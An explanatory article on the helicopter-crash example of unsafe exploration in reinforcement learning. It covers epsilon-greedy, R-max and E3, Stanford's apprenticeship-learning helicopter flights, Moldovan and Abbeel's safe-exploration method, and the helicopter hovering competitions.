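# The helicopter crash example of unsafe exploration in reinforcement learning

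## What does the helicopter example say, and why does exploration make a crash likely?

The helicopter crash example illustrates how a machine that learns by trial and error can wreck itself before it has finished learning. A robot helicopter tries a control movement whose effect it cannot predict, and flies into the ground. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used the example to explain "safe exploration", one of its five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Safe exploration means learning about an unknown environment while avoiding catastrophic or irreversible outcomes.

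In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Suppose the program has to keep a helicopter hovering over a fixed spot. Several times a second, it reads the helicopter's position, speed and tilt, which together make up the state, and picks an action, which is a setting of the rotor controls. The helicopter then enters a new state, and the program receives a reward that is high if the helicopter has stayed near the spot and low if it has drifted off. The program's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

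The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the helicopter's state has to include its speed, because position alone does not determine where it will be next.

At first, the learner doesn't know the probabilities, and usually doesn't know the rewards either. It can act on what it already believes, which researchers call exploitation, or it can explore by taking actions that don't look best now to learn what they do. Some exploration is unavoidable. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) point out in *R-max* that a learner without prior knowledge can't conclude that an action is right in some state until it has tried the other actions there and compared the results. In most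 states of a hovering helicopter, trying the other actions does little harm. But when the helicopter is two metres above the grass and sinking fast, the right action is to add power, and the learner can only make the comparison by also trying to cut power, which can cause a crash.

### The 2016 passage

Amodei and colleagues introduce the helicopter by contrasting the real world with video games. In an Atari game, an exploratory action can do only limited harm, such as losing the player some points or letting an enemy do some damage. In the real world, a bad action may destroy the learner or trap it in a state it cannot leave. "Robot helicopters may run into the ground or damage property," they write, and industrial control systems could also cause serious trouble. They add that two common exploration methods, epsilon-greedy and R-max, "make no attempt to avoid these dangerous situations".

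The helicopter example is an illustration. Amodei and colleagues name no aircraft, report no crash and describe no helicopter experiment of their own. Other examples make the same point. Earlier in the paper, a fictional cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, announced the paper for Google using the mop example and didn't mention a helicopter. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) uses an agent that should learn to navigate its environment without ever falling off a ledge. Since the claim about helicopters isn't based on a real incident, it depends on how the two exploration methods work.

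### Epsilon-greedy and R-max

A program that uses epsilon-greedy estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state. At every step, it takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε. With the small remaining probability ε (epsilon, say 1% or 10%), it picks any available action with equal probability. It then observes the reward and the new state, corrects the estimate for the action it took, and repeats. The random choice doesn't depend on where the helicopter is, so a random action is as likely to cut the lift at one metre as at a hundred.

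R-max involves no dice. Brafman and Tennenholtz designed it for games against an opponent, and an MDP is simply the case in which the opponent has only one move. There it goes as follows:

1. Start with a model in which every action in every state pays the maximum reward, Rmax, and leads to a fictitious extra state where the maximum reward goes on for ever. Mark every pair of state and action "unknown".
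2. Compute the policy that earns the most over the next T steps according to this model, and follow it.
3. After each action, record the reward and the state that came next.
4. Once a pair has enough recorded outcomes, mark it "known", put the observed frequencies in place of the fictitious ones, and return to step 2.

The program always chooses the action its model rates highest, and the model assigns the maximum reward to anything untried, so the program tries new things. Suppose that hovering earns 0.8 per step out of a maximum of 1, and that the program plans ten steps ahead. Hovering is then worth 8. The program has never cut the power at three metres, so the model rates that at 10, and the program cuts the power.

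One crash would not correct the error. In the published algorithm, the program stores the bad reward after the first try but keeps the fictitious transition until it has recorded a set number of outcomes for that action. The fatal manoeuvre is therefore now worth 0 + 9 × 1 = 9, still more than hovering. The set number is greater than (4NTRmax/ε)³, where N is the number of states and ε now stands for the error in average reward that the designer will tolerate. For a toy world of ten states, with T = 10, Rmax = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives 4,000³, or 64 billion tries. Anyone using R-max in practice would set the number far lower than this worst-case proof requires, but even two tries are too many when the first destroys the helicopter.

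Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that R-max very probably reaches a near-optimal average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This guarantee doesn't rule out a crash, because they score a policy by what it earns from the worst possible starting state. Every policy earns nothing forever from a wreck, so once the model includes a wreck, every policy scores zero and R-max meets the guarantee even if it crashes the helicopter. They wrote that their results are "primarily interesting" where every state can be reached from every other, a property called ergodicity. This property doesn't hold if the helicopter can crash, because it can't return to flight from a wreck.

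Adding a huge penalty for crashing helps an agent that can already predict what leads to a crash. Otherwise, the agent has to crash to learn about the penalty, unless it can generalise from near misses.

### Random actions and sustained ones

Random actions can explain a crash under epsilon-greedy, but R-max can crash the helicopter without taking any. Retellings of the example often blame randomness. Silverton Consulting's *Safe AI* (2022), a consultant's blog post, describes the danger as exploration "at random", which could destroy the helicopter and whatever or whoever is near it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) begins its account of safe exploration with algorithms that occasionally take a random action. Amodei and colleagues argue that exploration that follows one coherent plan over a longer time could do more harm than random actions, since "a coherently chosen bad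 policy may be more insidious than mere random actions".

Their example of coherent exploration is bootstrapped DQN, which Osband, Blundell and colleagues introduced a few months earlier in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016). The program trains several sets of value estimates at the same time (ten in the Atari experiments). At the start of each episode, which is one complete attempt at the task, it picks one set at random and acts on that set until the episode ends.

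Persistent exploration is attractive because it can speed up learning. Osband and colleagues built a chain of N states with the large reward at the far end, so that only a long run of moves in the same direction finds it. Methods that make a fresh random choice at every step, which they call dithering, need at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average, or more than a million for 31 states. Bootstrapped DQN handled long chains, and over 49 Atari games it reached human-level scores 30% faster on average than the standard method. In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) similarly argue that the main weakness of epsilon-greedy is its lack of persistence. They propose repeating each random action for a random length of time.

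A helicopter can recover from a brief bad action but crash if the action persists. If it loses all its lift for a tenth of a second, it falls about five centimetres, and the next sensible action can stop the fall. After two seconds without lift, it has fallen nearly 20 metres and is descending at almost 20 metres a second. The claim is therefore plausible, though Amodei and colleagues offer it only as a possibility and cite no measurement of harm. The experiments on bootstrapped DQN don't measure harm either, because in the chain task the agent returns to the start after every episode, whatever it did. However, a method that needs far fewer flights to learn also has fewer opportunities to crash.

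### How small risks add up

The numbers in this example are invented. A helicopter makes ten decisions a second during a ten-minute flight, or 6,000 in total. It explores by epsilon-greedy with ε at 1%, so about 60 of those decisions are random. If one random action in 1,000 puts the helicopter into a state from which it cannot recover, the chance of a crash during the flight is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 6%. Fifty flights contain about 3,000 random actions, which raises the chance of a crash to 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

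Lowering ε makes each flight safer but also slows learning. At 0.1%, the risk of a crash drops to 0.6% per flight and 26% over 50 flights, but the learner gathers only a tenth of the exploratory experience. If it needs 3,000 random actions to learn the task, it will now need 500 flights and run the same 95% risk. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how risk compounds in the same way for a program that learns when to hand control irreversibly to a recovery system. Even with a low ε, an accidental handover becomes very likely in an episode of hundreds or thousands of steps.

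The calculation is crude because it treats every random action as equally dangerous. The same action may be harmless at 100 metres and fatal at two, so an operator who keeps the early flights high will probably do better than 6%. But as long as the risk per exploratory action stays above some fixed positive level, the chance of a crash approaches certainty as the number of these actions grows.

A crash in a simulator destroys no real helicopter. The episode ends, the program returns the simulated helicopter to its starting point, and the learner keeps a record of which action in which state came before the crash. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) reports tests on a task of this kind. A simulated helicopter has to hover for 6,000 steps, as many as in the invented flight, and a crash ends the episode early. For each learning method, the paper reports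 the average number of crashes over 5,000 episodes. At the invented flight's crash risk of about 6%, 5,000 real flights would destroy about 290 helicopters. A learner with only one real helicopter would have to stop after recording its first crash.

### The hard-coded climb

Engineers can protect a real helicopter from this risk, as Amodei and colleagues readily acknowledge. They first suggest having a fixed routine take over from the learned policy and spin the propellers to gain altitude whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes a variant in which a hover policy takes over if the helicopter is too low or too fast.

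Amodei and colleagues write that such a rule works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them ahead of time. They contrast this with programs that run a power grid or carry out a search-and-rescue operation, which may fail in far too many ways to list. Even the climb rule works only if nothing is overhead and the helicopter is upright. If the helicopter is upside down, adding the usual thrust drives it into the ground.

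They would therefore prefer a general method, which even for the helicopter would simplify the design and reduce machine-specific engineering. They are optimistic because a little prior knowledge is often enough to avoid danger. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. They sort the research into six approaches: reward criteria that give more weight to rare disasters, demonstrations by an expert, exploration in simulation, exploration within bounds known to be safe, oversight by a trusted policy that can rescue the helicopter, and oversight by a human. For demonstrations, they cite a 2005 paper by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng of Stanford, who had already warned that exploration could crash a real helicopter.

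## How did the Stanford helicopters learn to fly without exploring?

In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2005) warned about running E3, then a leading exploration algorithm, on the autonomous helicopter they were working on at Stanford. E3 would "aggressively explore different parts of the state-space", including parts where the helicopter crashes. They also warned that E3 might cause a chemical plant to explode.

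The 2016 paper cites this work for apprenticeship learning, which means learning a task from an expert's demonstrations. It gives no citation for its sentence about robot helicopters running into the ground. The example probably comes from Abbeel and Ng, though, because the sentence then mentions industrial control systems, much as they mentioned a helicopter and then a chemical plant.

### What E3 would do with a helicopter

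Kearns and Singh (2002) designed E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit") in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. E3 counts how often it has tried each action in each state. When it has too little data about a state, it takes the action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action there often enough, it marks the state as known.

Whenever the program reaches a known state, it builds a model of the known states and treats all other states as one extra state. It first calculates which policy earns the most reward within the known states, and follows that policy if its reward is close to the best possible. Otherwise it calculates a second policy, this time with the maximum reward for reaching the extra state and zero for everything else. Kearns and Singh proved that one of the two policies always works. If the best policy overall doesn't earn its reward among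 the known states, it must have a fair chance of leaving them, so the program can find a policy that leaves them too.

The second calculation gives hovering no value, so the resulting policy keeps the helicopter in the air only when that helps it reach a state for which it has no data. There, the program tries whichever control movement it has tried least. R-max merges the two calculations into one but tends to produce the same kind of policy early on. A year later, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues wrote in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* that such policies "do not even try to fly the helicopter well" and would therefore "invariably" crash it.

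"Invariably" is a bit strong, because E3 stops exploring once the known states offer nearly the best reward, and Kearns and Singh stress that it may never need a complete model. Neither Stanford paper reports flying a helicopter with E3, so the crash is a prediction. It is very likely to be right, because a helicopter that starts with no data has to try every control movement many times in a state before that state counts as known. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (Henaff, 2019) extended the idea behind E3 to infinite state spaces by keeping several models and steering towards states where their predictions disagree.

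### The rotor head

In a footnote, Abbeel and Ng report one real crash, the first of their helicopter project. It happened while a human pilot was exploring the aircraft's limits by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges. The strain made the rotor head disintegrate in mid-air.

This is good evidence that exploration can destroy a helicopter, but no learning algorithm was flying this one. The accident also differs from the one in the 2016 paper. The helicopter broke up before it hit anything, so a hard-coded climb near the ground wouldn't have saved it. A learned model might not have helped either. The Stanford models describe the helicopter's position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation, but not the strain on its rotor head, so a program planning with such a model could not have predicted this failure.

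### Record, fit, fly, repeat

Abbeel and Ng proposed to leave deliberate exploration out of the learning program altogether. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. A pilot flies the task several times. The program records the states and control movements, and works out the pilot's average total reward.
2. The program fits a dynamics model to all the recordings so far. The model predicts the next state from the present state and action.
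3. It computes a policy that earns close to the most reward possible in the model.
4. It flies that policy several times on the real helicopter and records the flights.
5. If the average reward is about as good as the pilot's, it stops. Otherwise, it adds the new recordings to the old ones and returns to step 2.

Every policy flown on the real helicopter is an exploitation policy, the program's current best attempt at the task. Engineers already did something similar by hand. When a controller worked in their simulator but failed in the air, they adjusted the simulator until it predicted the failure, then designed a new controller. Abbeel and Ng wanted to know when this procedure reliably ends with a good policy.

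The pilot doesn't have to be good, although the 2016 paper describes apprenticeship learning as starting from near-optimal demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's proof only needs a starting model that is accurate for at least one good policy. A few good flights among many bad ones are enough, and so are bad flights that happen to pass through the right states. But the proof only guarantees that the final policy will very probably do nearly as well as the pilot, so the guarantee is weak if the pilot is.

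### How accurate does the model have to be?

The program chooses its policy inside the model, so the proof needs a link between what a policy earns there and what it earns in the air. Abbeel and Ng use a result called the Simulation Lemma:

|U_M(π) − U_M̂(π)| ≤ H²εR_max + ηHR_max

- M is the real helicopter's Markov decision process. M̂ is the model, which differs from M only in its transition probabilities.
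- π is a policy. U_M(π) is the total reward it earns on average in a real flight, and U_M̂(π) is the total that the model predicts.
- H is the number of steps in a flight.
- R_max is the largest possible reward for one step. Rewards are never negative.
- ε measures the model's error over some set of well-modelled pairs of state and action. For every pair in the set, the predicted and true probabilities of what happens next differ by at most ε for any event.
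- η is the largest allowed probability that π strays outside that set at some point in a real flight.

Suppose H = 100, which is ten seconds of flight at ten decisions a second, and R_max = 1, ε = 0.00001 and η = 0.001. The first term is 100² × 0.00001 × 1 = 0.1, and the second is 0.001 × 100 × 1 = 0.1. The model's prediction is therefore within 0.2 of the truth, on a scale of up to about 100.

The horizon H appears squared because an early error affects every later step. After t steps, the chance that the model and the real flight have diverged is at most about tε, and each step after they diverge can add up to R_max to the error. The lemma therefore requires a very accurate model. With ε = 0.01, which seems fairly accurate, the first term alone is 100 and the bound is useless. The second term assumes that a flight that leaves the well-modelled set earns a completely different reward from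 the one predicted.

Kearns and Singh's earlier version of the lemma required accurate estimates for every state in the model. Abbeel and Ng's version requires accuracy only in the states the policy is likely to visit. If a policy almost never turns the helicopter upside down, the model can predict inverted flight very badly and still predict that policy's reward well.

### Why the failures run out

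Suppose the pilot averages 90 points per flight. The model has plenty of data on what the pilot does, so it also predicts about 90 for the pilot's policy. The program then searches for the policy that scores best in the model. The pilot's policy is one of the options, so the one it picks has a predicted score of about 90 or more. The program flies this policy and scores 70.

The prediction was wrong by at least 20 points. By the lemma, that can only happen if the policy had an appreciable chance of visiting states and actions that the model predicts badly. The failed flights therefore tend to supply data on those states and actions, and the next model will predict them better. If the number of states and actions is finite, each state-action pair needs only a limited number of visits before its estimates are accurate, so eventually no inaccurate pairs are left to cause another failure.

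A real helicopter has continuous states, which can't be counted, so Abbeel and Ng assume that the next state depends linearly on the controls and on certain features of the present state, plus random noise. They show that over N rounds the number of badly predicted steps grows roughly as the square root of N. But N failed rounds would require a number of bad predictions proportional to N. Both can't be true for large N, so the program must have stopped by then. They also had to show that data from failed flights wouldn't spoil what the model had learned from the pilot, and their proof holds even if an adversary chooses the extra data.

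The bound on the number of rounds is polynomial, but it can still be very large. The toy world used earlier for R-max has ten states, ten steps and a tolerance of 0.1 per step. With two actions and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, Abbeel and Ng's formula for the finite case allows about 8 trillion rounds, each with some 445,000 test flights. The proof shows why the procedure can't keep failing forever, but estimating how many crashes to expect in practice requires looking at the actual flights.

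### The flights

Programs had learned to hover real helicopters before the 2005 paper. Bagnell and Schneider (2001), in *Autonomous Helicopter Control using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods*, flew one with a learned controller at Carnegie Mellon. They judged each candidate controller by its performance over a range of plausible models, because a controller tuned only to the most likely model may depend on that model's mistakes. Ng, Kim, Jordan and colleagues (2003), in *Autonomous Helicopter Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a model to a helicopter and used it to train a controller to hover and fly several manoeuvres from a radio-controlled helicopter competition.

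In *Inverted Autonomous Helicopter Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Coates and colleagues (2004) then used a computer to keep a helicopter hovering upside down. Their model had the form that Abbeel and Ng's proof assumes for continuous states, and they estimated its parameters from flight data.

In the 2006 paper, Abbeel and colleagues used the 2005 algorithm to fly an XCell Tempest, a competition model helicopter about 1.4 metres long and weighing 13 pounds. It performed forward flips, sideways rolls and two kinds of "funnel", in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle with its nose or its tail pointing at the centre. The first model was good enough for the flips and rolls, while the funnels took two more iterations of the algorithm, three in total. In the tail-in funnel, the helicopter flew twelve circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres, while expert pilots can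 keep that up for only one or two.

For the flips and rolls, the researchers built the starting model from only five minutes of upright flight, because the sensors worked less well upside down. The program then flew a helicopter through inverted positions that were not in the data. This worked because the researchers assumed that, apart from gravity, the forces on the helicopter did not depend on which way up it was. The starting model's accuracy came from that assumption as much as from the pilot.

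Choosing the reward was harder. It combined 24 quantities, such as position error and abrupt control changes, and each needed a weight. The researchers first tried an algorithm that infers these weights from a pilot's flying, but the weights it produced along the way were "often unsafe to fly". They then adjusted the weights by hand, comparing the helicopter's flights with the pilot's. An exploitation policy tries to maximise the reward, so the wrong weights can make it dangerous even without exploration.

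By 2010 the method was much more capable. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng built a rough general model from 20 minutes of flight data, which they could reuse for every manoeuvre. For each new manoeuvre or airshow, the pilot gave about ten demonstrations and the researchers kept the best five or so. Their program aligned these in time, estimated the flight the pilot had been trying to make, and fitted a more accurate model to each part of it. They could teach a new manoeuvre in less than an hour, and the pilot agreed that the computer flew better than the demonstrations.

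Flight data kept improving the model, as in the 2005 algorithm. On the first autonomous run of one airshow, the typical position error was 3.29 metres, and adding data from the computer's own flights cut it to 1.75 metres. The helicopter also landed 25 times without damage with its engine disabled, using the air rushing through the rotor to keep it turning. But 25 landings is a small sample. If each landing had an 11% chance of causing damage, all 25 would still be free of damage about one time in twenty.

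### Who did the exploring?

The pilots, rather than the learning programs, explored on purpose, taking actions to learn their effects. The five minutes of data for the flips consisted of "frequency sweeps", in which the pilot works each control back and forth to show how the helicopter responds. In 2010 the pilot added sudden movements of each stick because they reduced the amount of data needed. The pilot who broke the rotor head was exploring in the same way, but more violently.

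An expert pilot can usually tell how far it is safe to go, and the researchers could also choose which flight conditions to collect data in. For the engine-off landings, Abbeel and colleagues note that large control movements would slow the rotor and could make the helicopter impossible to control. They kept the pilot's movements gentle during those descents and learned most of the effects of large movements from ordinary powered flight. The Stanford method left much of the exploration to a person who already knew what was dangerous, so it can't start with a machine that nobody knows how to operate.

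### Are exploitation policies safe?

The 2005 theorem limits the number of rounds but doesn't directly limit crashes. A failed round could be a wobbly hover or a wreck. Even the final policy may crash sometimes, because the theorem is about average reward and a crash loses at most the reward for the rest of the flight. A policy that matches the pilot in 99 flights and crashes at take-off in the hundredth earns 99% of the pilot's average, which would be within a modest tolerance.

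The theorem also assumes that every trial starts from the same range of starting states, however the last one ended. Kearns and Singh had chosen not to assume such a "reset", which they saw as making the learner's job easier. The Stanford team could come fairly close to meeting this assumption because its helicopters were off-the-shelf hobby kits, and it could build another after a crash. With a full-sized helicopter, one bad trial could end the experiment.

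The proof also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters describes the helicopter correctly. Abbeel and colleagues concede that this is "highly unlikely to hold true" for a real helicopter, whose motion depends on airflow that their model leaves out. In some aggressive manoeuvres, their simpler model got the vertical acceleration wrong by as much as 3g, three times the acceleration of gravity. They report that the procedure still worked very well in their flights, though this doesn't follow from the proof.

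The method is supposed to be safer in practice because exploitation policies are gentler than exploration policies. Abbeel and Ng support this with another footnote, which reports that none of their exploitation policies, "out of many dozens", had ever deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth like the pilot in the rotor-head crash. This evidence is useful but narrow. It doesn't rule out crashes under those policies, and neither the 2005 paper nor its 2006 and 2010 successors give a count of crashes.

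Some of the early controllers in the 2006 flights flew badly even though they weren't exploring. They switched rapidly between low and high control values on the real helicopter because they were designed to maximise reward in a model that didn't penalise such behaviour enough. The researchers had to add a penalty for abrupt control changes. Planning in a learned model generally has this weakness, because the program will choose a violent manoeuvre if the model wrongly predicts that it will work very well. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a blog post about the 2005 paper, raises a related worry about "double approximation", where an approximate policy is computed on an approximate model. In Abbeel and Ng's proof, the program discovers the model's mistake by flying the bad policy.

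At Stanford, a safety pilot could take over when that happened. In the 2010 set-up, the computer's commands reached the helicopter only while the pilot held down a switch on the transmitter, and releasing the switch returned control to the pilot. The theorem doesn't account for a safety pilot, and some of the policies that ended harmlessly may have done so because the real helicopter had one.

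## Can a learner explore and still avoid the crash?

A beginner with a radio-controlled helicopter spins up the blades until it barely lifts off, then puts it straight back down. After a few repeats, the beginner goes slightly higher and tries the other controls, but stays low enough to land safely by shutting the helicopter off. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) wanted exploration algorithms to behave similarly.

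In a 2011 workshop paper of the same title, Moldovan and Abbeel explained why a pilot's demonstrations may not be enough. A helicopter that has learned an aerobatic manoeuvre from a few demonstrations has an inaccurate model, and the pilot may not have flown the manoeuvre perfectly. To improve, the helicopter has to try variations that nobody has shown it. Crashes are expensive to repair, but no method can rule out every accident, so Moldovan and Abbeel accept a low probability of crashing.

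### Keeping a way home

The guarantees for R-max and E3 are useful only in an ergodic world, which Moldovan and Abbeel describe informally as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They don't help with the helicopter, because it can't recover from a crash.

They therefore define safety as keeping a way home. The program follows an exploration policy until some random time T, when an operator recalls the helicopter, perhaps because it is low on fuel. The program then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is some return policy for which

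Pr(the helicopter gets home | explore until T, then return) ≥ δ

The user chooses δ, the safety level. At δ = 0.98, the helicopter must have at least a 98% chance of getting home. This probability accounts for both bad luck, such as a gust of wind, and uncertainty about how the helicopter responds. The program represents this uncertainty as a belief, which assigns a probability to each MDP that might describe the real world. The recall has the same small probability of coming at every step. If that probability is one in 1,000, as in the paper's largest experiment, an outing lasts 1,000 steps on average.

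Listing the safe states and forbidding all others does not work in general, because safety can depend on how often the program visits a state. Suppose that each pass through a gap between two trees carries a 1% risk of a crash, and the required chance of survival is 98%. Two passes leave a 98.01% chance of survival, but a third reduces it to about 97%. The program therefore has to judge whole policies rather than individual states.

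For helicopters, though, the workshop paper recommends a list of safe conditions. Experienced pilots can specify the ranges of tilt, position, speed and rotation from which the helicopter would land safely if someone shut off the controls. The objection matters more for machines whose dangers nobody can list in advance.

Uncertainty about the world adds another problem, because a way home can exist without the program being able to identify it. Suppose there are two possible routes home, one of them is a dead end, and the program has no information about which. It then has only an even chance of choosing the right one. The definition therefore requires a single return policy that is likely to work across all the worlds that are possible given the program's information.

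Planning for the average of those worlds doesn't work either. Suppose a rover can roll down a slope, but the only way back is over a step it hasn't seen yet. There is an 80% chance that the step is low enough to climb. If it is too high, every attempt will fail. But in the average world, each attempt has an 80% chance of success, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get home, even though its actual chance is 80%.

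### A stricter condition that computers can check

Checking the definition exactly is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a map. The puzzle is to decide whether all the conditions in a list can hold together, where each condition holds if at least one of three statements is true. On the map, the way home has one stage for each condition. Each stage has three paths, and each path is open only if the matching statement is true. A program that could always tell whether there was any chance of getting home could therefore solve the puzzle.

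Their solution is a stricter condition that is much easier to check. The program does plan in the average world, but it subtracts a penalty for each action with uncertain effects. For action a in state s, the penalty is

σ(s, a) = Σ_s′ E[min(0, P(s′) − p(s′))]

Here P(s′) is the probability of moving to state s′ in one possible world, p(s′) is the average of that probability over all possible worlds, and E also averages over them. If the program knows exactly how likely each result of an action is, the penalty is zero.

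The penalty for the unseen step is −0.32 per attempt. In the average world, the rover needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the penalties add up to −0.4 and lower the estimated chance of getting home from 100% to 60%. The true chance is 80%. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the estimate with penalties is never higher than the true chance. One of their small test worlds also has an 80% chance of a way back, and there too the method estimated the risk at twice its true value.

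The program then plans in two steps:

1. Find the return policy with the best penalised chance of getting home from each state.
2. Find the policy that explores the most while keeping the penalised chance of getting home, averaged over the possible recall times, at δ or above.

The second step is a constrained MDP, and standard methods can solve both steps efficiently. The program can still use the exploration bonus from R-max to decide what is worth exploring, but the stricter condition will make it reject some safe policies.

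### The simulated rover

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover, using height data for a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars divided into squares 20 metres wide. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. They measured how much the rover reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map over 15,000 steps of exploration.

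| Safety level δ | Reduction in map uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None (unsafe exploration) | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The unsafe rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned little more. Even the most cautious rover in the table learned more than twice as much, so the safety constraint helped exploration here. A rover that applied the 98% requirement to the average world without penalties did as badly as the unsafe one. Safe exploration was impossible at δ = 1.

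Lower safety levels allowed much more exploration, but Moldovan and Abbeel give one result per level and don't say how often a rover would get stuck at each. Their paper begins with a helicopter example, but they didn't test their method on a helicopter. The rover's world had only 5,000 squares, and planning took seconds per step on their computer. A helicopter controller that makes ten decisions a second has a tenth of a second for each, and the helicopter's position, speed, tilt and rotation can vary continuously.

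### What a 98% guarantee allows

A 98% chance of getting home is high for one outing but low for a long project. Over 50 independent outings, the chance of at least one loss can be as high as 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. To keep the total risk at 2%, each outing would need a safety level of about 99.96%.

In practice the outings wouldn't be fully independent. If much of the risk comes from ignorance about the helicopter, each safe return provides data that can make the next outing safer. But the guarantee depends on the program's initial belief. If the program starts out assigning almost no probability to a real danger, it can calculate a 98% chance of getting home when the true chance is much lower.

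The published algorithm also replans after every step, and each time it makes the current state the new "home". *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes the method as ensuring that the learner can always return to its current state. If the rover risks a slope and gets trapped in a crater, the crater becomes home, and the rover can again satisfy the constraint by driving around inside it. The 2% limit therefore applies to each new plan and doesn't cap the risk over a whole mission.

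### Bounded exploration and trusted policies

Amodei and colleagues cite this work under "bounded exploration", one of their six approaches. If every action within some region is recoverable, or can do only limited harm, the learner can explore freely there. Their example is a quadcopter flying far enough from the ground for a human or another policy to rescue it. The beginner in Moldovan and Abbeel's example stays low for the same reason. The safe region depends on which rescue is available, since shutting off the power works at ankle height but is dangerous at 20 metres.

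They also cite *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), which describes a program that expands its safe region as it explores. The program starts from a few states known to be safe and measures a safety quantity, such as the steepness of the ground, as it moves. The method assumes that this quantity can't change too abruptly between neighbouring states. For example, if the reading is at least 10 here, safety requires at least 4, and the reading can fall by at most 2 per metre, then everywhere within 3 metres is safe. Before adding a state to the region, the program also checks that it can get there and back through safe states.

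Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their program never enters an unsafe state and explores everything it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy. It also avoids the large optimisation problem that Moldovan and Abbeel's program solves at every step. But it requires an exact model, in advance, of where each action leads. That is a reasonable assumption for the slow rover they simulated on a map, but much less reasonable for a helicopter in wind.

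In a related approach, "trusted policy oversight", the learner may try an action only if a trusted policy could recover from the result. Amodei and colleagues say that diving towards the ground is fine if the helicopter can pull out in time. Suppose it is descending at 20 metres a second and the trusted policy can slow it by 10 metres a second every second. It needs 20 metres to stop, so the dive is acceptable at a height of 30 metres. If the model is wrong and the true rate of slowing is only 6, the helicopter needs 33 metres and hits the ground.

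### The hovering competitions

The 2008 and 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competitions tested learners on a simulated helicopter without giving them a pilot's demonstrations. *Learning Autonomous Helicopter Flight with Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Martín H. and de Lope, 2009) describes the simulator, which came from Stanford and modelled the XCell Tempest that Abbeel's team had flown. The program had to keep the helicopter hovering near a fixed point for ten minutes, making ten decisions a second. Each test run was 1,000 such flights in a wind pattern new to the program.

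A flight counted as a crash if the helicopter did any of the following:

- moved more than 20 metres from the target;
- exceeded 5 metres a second along any axis;
- turned faster than two revolutions a second about any axis;
- tilted or turned more than 30 degrees from its target orientation.

The program lost points at every step for being away from the target, for moving and for turning. After a crash, it lost the maximum number of points for every remaining step, which came to about ten million if it crashed immediately. The organisers supplied a baseline policy that never crashed but couldn't hold the helicopter close to the target.

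Koppejan and Whiteson won the 2008 competition by doing most of their exploration beforehand. They used an evolutionary method, which repeatedly makes small changes to a neural network and keeps the versions that fly best. The method needed tens of thousands of simulated flights, so they evolved ten policies in advance, one for each of ten practice winds. In each test run, their program tried all ten policies and used the best one for the remaining 990 flights, none of which crashed.

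In 2009 the wind could change during a flight, and in practice this approach now crashed in about one run in ten. Koppejan and Whiteson therefore collected data with only their two most reliable policies, flying each once. Their program fitted a model to the data, evolved three new policies in that model, tried each once and kept the best of the five. It handed control to a fallback policy if the helicopter drifted more than half a metre from the target or started moving or turning too fast.

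Their entry was the best in 19 of the 20 test runs. In the last run, it crashed on the third flight while trying one of the policies it had evolved in the model. The crash penalty outweighed the entry's lead from the other 19 runs, so the entry finished second.

When Koppejan and Whiteson investigated the crash, they found that the safeguard had detected the danger and switched to the fallback policy, but the fallback couldn't steady the helicopter. In their other crashes too, the safeguard had detected the danger well in advance. They concluded that the fallback was at fault. They had evolved it to hover well in still air, and it had seemed safe in practice, but they had never trained it to recover a helicopter that was already in danger.

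The program had crashed in about 1% of runs. After they replaced its fallback policy with the organisers' baseline policy, it didn't crash in any of 300 test runs. At the earlier crash rate, that would happen only about one time in twenty, so this is fairly good evidence that the baseline was a better fallback. The result also suggests that a trusted policy should be tested in the dangerous states where it will have to take over, since a policy that works well in normal flight may not work well there.

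A safe fallback isn't always available. Koppejan and Whiteson also built a harder version of the task in which the helicopter and its response to each control varied from run to run. They made the variation large enough that no single policy could fly every version without crashing. The best they could do was evolve a starting policy on many simulated helicopters to make the first flight less risky.

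### Exploring around a baseline

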